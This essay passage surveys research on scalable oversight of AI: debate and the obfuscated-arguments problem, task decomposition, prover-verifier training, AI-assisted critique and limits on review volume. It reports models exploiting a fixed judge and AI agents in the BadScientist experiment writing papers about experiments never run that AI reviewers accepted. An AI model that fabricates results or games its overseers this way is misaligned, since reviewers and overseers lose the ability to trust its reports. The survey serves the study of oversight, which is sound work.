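Debate can also fail when the opponent knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake, which is called the obfuscated-arguments problem. Suppose a debater defends a false conclusion with 100 difficult claims, one of which is false. The opponent can tell that the conclusion is false but may have no better way to find the false claim than to pick one at random. That works 1% of the time. Otherwise, the judge examines a true claim and the argument looks stronger than before. The debater who made the argument may not know which claim is false either.

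The flaw in the bus report is fairly easy to find, since anyone who questions the distance can look it up. A flaw in a long argument in mathematics or AI research could be much harder to find, especially if each step takes hours to check. Coherence would then mislead even a judge who understood its limits, because the judge would have no specific objection to weigh against it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) tries to solve this by changing the opponent's job. One model, the prover, breaks its argument into claims. The other, the estimator, doesn't have to find the false one and only gives each claim a probability. If the estimator gives each of the 100 claims a 99% chance of being true, and the claims are independent, the chance that they are all true is

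0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

The argument then no longer establishes its conclusion. To rescue it, the prover must pick an estimate and argue that it is wrong in a particular direction, and the debate continues on that claim. A prover who doesn't know which claim is false can't do this reliably, so the difficulty of finding the flaw now disadvantages the prover, who built the argument.

The guarantee requires a good argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change its conclusion. Some correct arguments are not stable. For example, a long proof can depend on every step, so slight doubts about each step add up to a large doubt about the whole. Without stability, an honest prover may be unable to win with a correct argument, but an honest estimator can still defeat an incorrect one. The protocol may therefore reject good work, which is less harmful in training than accepting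 bad work.

Other theoretical work suggests that a judge needs to read very little of a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many bits (single yes-or-no pieces of information) a judge must inspect to reach the right decision. For a computation made up of s elementary operations, the judge needs at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million operations.

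These results describe ideal debaters and an ideal judge. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), for example, represents human judgment as an oracle that a debater can consult a limited number of times, which doesn't describe a tired official who prefers the smoother argument. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* is more realistic here, because its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly, and someone has to measure both rates.

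### Smaller tasks and single steps

Another approach is to divide a task into parts small enough for a person to judge. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) traces the idea to a 2018 proposal called iterated amplification. It cites a 2021 project on summarising whole books as an early success, but adds that there is still little experimental evidence for such methods.

Dividing a review among several people can hide an error from all of them. Suppose the city gives each of the 30 pages of the bus report to a different reviewer. The reviewer of page 19 confirms the payback calculation and approves the page, and the reviewers of pages 11 and 28 are equally careful. The report still passes with the wrong distance unless the reviewer of page 4 has instructions to compare it with the agency's records. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns of similar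 failures, in which a subtask loses its context or the instructions leave out something important. It adds that some tasks don't divide cleanly.

Step-by-step supervision keeps the task whole but rewards each intermediate step separately, usually through a model trained to score steps. Unlike a single score for the final answer, this can teach a model where it went wrong. But a scorer that checks only whether each step follows from the last would approve everything in the bus report after page 4. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* reports that the evidence for this method comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check each step. In open-ended work by AI agents, a step such as deciding to trust a web page often has no reliable label.

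### Training models to write checkable work

A developer can also train a model to produce work that a weaker judge can check. Elasky and colleagues describe one such method, which Kirchner and colleagues introduced in 2024. A model called the prover learns over several rounds to write solutions that a small verifier can evaluate. Elasky and colleagues note that this training aims at clear reasoning rather than true conclusions.

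One difficulty is the "legibility tax", which is the accuracy a model loses when it must also make its work easy to check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by giving the two jobs to different models. One solves the problem, and a second, the translator, learns to rewrite the solution in a form a verifier can check. Because the translator can't change the answer, the system's accuracy doesn't fall.

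In the researchers' experiments, training was stable and the solutions seemed easier to follow. The researchers have not yet tested the translations with human readers, so it is unclear how much they would help a person find errors. A translator could improve the bus report considerably by listing the four figures the recommendation depends on, with a source for each. But it could also only make the pages read more smoothly, which might make the official more confident without informing them any better.

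### When authors and reviewers adapt to each other

Kenton's judge stayed the same while the model learned to exploit it, but in research publishing the reviewers can change too. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment called BadScientist, in which AI agents wrote papers about experiments they had never run. AI review systems accepted up to 82% of these papers, and some reviewers raised integrity concerns but still gave scores high enough for acceptance.

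The researchers then built a mathematical model of what could happen as such practices spread. In the model, authors either write papers mainly to get them accepted or do riskier, exploratory research, and reviewers either check carefully or rely on quick signs of quality. Careful reviewers accept 65% of exploratory papers and 45% of papers written for acceptance, while quick reviewers accept 45% and 65% respectively. Papers written for acceptance also take fewer resources to produce, a saving equal to a tenth of what an acceptance is worth to the author.

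If a share y of reviews is quick, the advantage of writing for acceptance is

−0.1 + 0.4y.

Authors therefore start switching to writing for acceptance once more than a quarter of reviews are quick. Reviewers prefer quick reviews once more than half of authors write for acceptance, because those papers add to their workload. Each change encourages the other, so the community settles into one of two stable states: either authors explore and reviewers check carefully, or authors write for acceptance and reviewers rely on quick signs.

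Both states have the same acceptance rate of 65%, so nobody could tell them apart by counting publications. If an accepted exploratory paper has a scientific value of 1 and an accepted paper written for acceptance has a value of 0.6, the average value per submission is 0.65 in the first state and 0.39 in the second. In the example, getting out of the second state would require careful outside reviews of more than 75% of papers, and weaker reforms could fail completely.

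The figures are illustrative, and the model is not a forecast. The loss of value also depends on assuming that papers written for acceptance are worth less. If they were worth 1.2, the same behaviour would raise the average to 0.78. The model is useful mainly for showing how a review system could get worse even when authors and reviewers respond sensibly to their incentives.

### Is checking easier than producing?

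Much of the optimism about oversight rests on the idea that checking work is easier than doing it. Saunders and colleagues write that "recognizing errors is easier than avoiding them."

In computer science, for example, a puzzle might ask for a set of true-or-false values that satisfies a long list of conditions. Finding a solution may take a long search, but anyone can check a proposed one by going through the conditions one by one. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that an AI model can therefore prove a solution exists by providing it. Nobody knows of a similarly short proof, in general, that a puzzle has no solution. A debate between ideal players can settle that question too, along with many harder ones.

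Showing that a long report is sound is more like showing that a puzzle has no solution, because a reviewer has to rule out a serious error in every figure the report depends on, as well as any important omission. But one wrong distance is enough to prove that the bus report is flawed, and the official can confirm the error in a few minutes once somebody points to it.

Checking can also become the slow part when an AI model does the writing. A transport economist may be able to check a report faster than write one, but still need two days to check a report that a model wrote in minutes. The claim that checking is easier than producing holds best when the work comes with something that shows whether it is correct, such as a formal proof or a link to the agency's records.

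### Can AI assistance keep up?

If checking has become the slow part, AI models could do more of it. The Alignment Forum post *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* calls such help a critical step in the most realistic plans for making powerful AI systems safe. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but that their ability to criticise improved even faster. In more recent tests, AI models found far more planted errors in medical papers than human reviewers had.

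There are also reasons to doubt scalable oversight. Elasky and colleagues cite a study by Engels and colleagues that tested four kinds of oversight and found that each succeeded less often as the supervised model grew stronger. McAleese and Trębacz at OpenAI acknowledge in *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* that some tasks may be too complex for even an expert to evaluate with a model's help.

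The case for AI assistance is strongest when the assistant produces a specific objection. If an AI critic gives an input that makes a program fail, the reviewer can run the program and doesn't have to trust the critic. The reviewer can't check a report of no errors this way. The reliability of such a report depends on how often the critic misses errors of the relevant kind, which someone has to measure with planted errors or known mistakes.

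*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) describes ways that automating AI R&D could help or hinder oversight. AI systems that do research leave logs that reviewers can inspect, and automation could give human staff more time for oversight. But it could also produce more work to review and leave people with less of the hands-on knowledge they need to spot mistakes. The paper says there is little data on how often errors introduced by AI escape human review.

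### Limiting the work that needs review

Some researchers argue that institutions should rely less on judging content and more on controlling how work arrives. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, starts from a simple condition. If V is the number of submissions, L is the time needed to review each one properly and C is the reviewers' available time, then proper review is possible only when

V × L ≤ C.

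If the total load grows by 30% a year and the number of reviewers does not, doubling the reviewers' capacity once offsets only about 2.6 years of growth (ln 2 / ln 1.3). Slowing the growth has a more lasting effect. Naito therefore proposes scoring each submission by features that anyone can count, such as its pages and claims, and limiting the total that enters review. Polished writing would not improve a submission's score.

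Evidence from patent offices supports the concern about overload. When examiners get less time for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. However, limiting volume doesn't help anyone tell a correct submission from a flawed one. Naito presents his scheme as a way to gain time. In his simulations, which use assumed growth rates, it postpones overload by three years in the median case.

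He also restricts the argument to institutions that can't control how much people submit, such as courts, journals and patent offices. An AI company decides how much work its own agents do, so it could limit them to what its staff can review, though this would slow the work somewhat. Controls on the process don't remove the need for human judgment. In the social science experiment by Zhu and colleagues, early approvals and fixed programs reduced critical failures, but a person still had to decide whether each research method made sense.

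Very little of the evidence for any of these positions comes from AI agents that work for days. Carro's debaters had three turns of about 100 words each, and Kenton's model solved mathematics problems with a single final answer. In *Position*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that coding agents already write changes that are longer than the reference solutions for the same problems. They add that tests written by the same AI system are not independent evidence that its code works. Bodkin and colleagues know of no research on how people could oversee the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research would produce.
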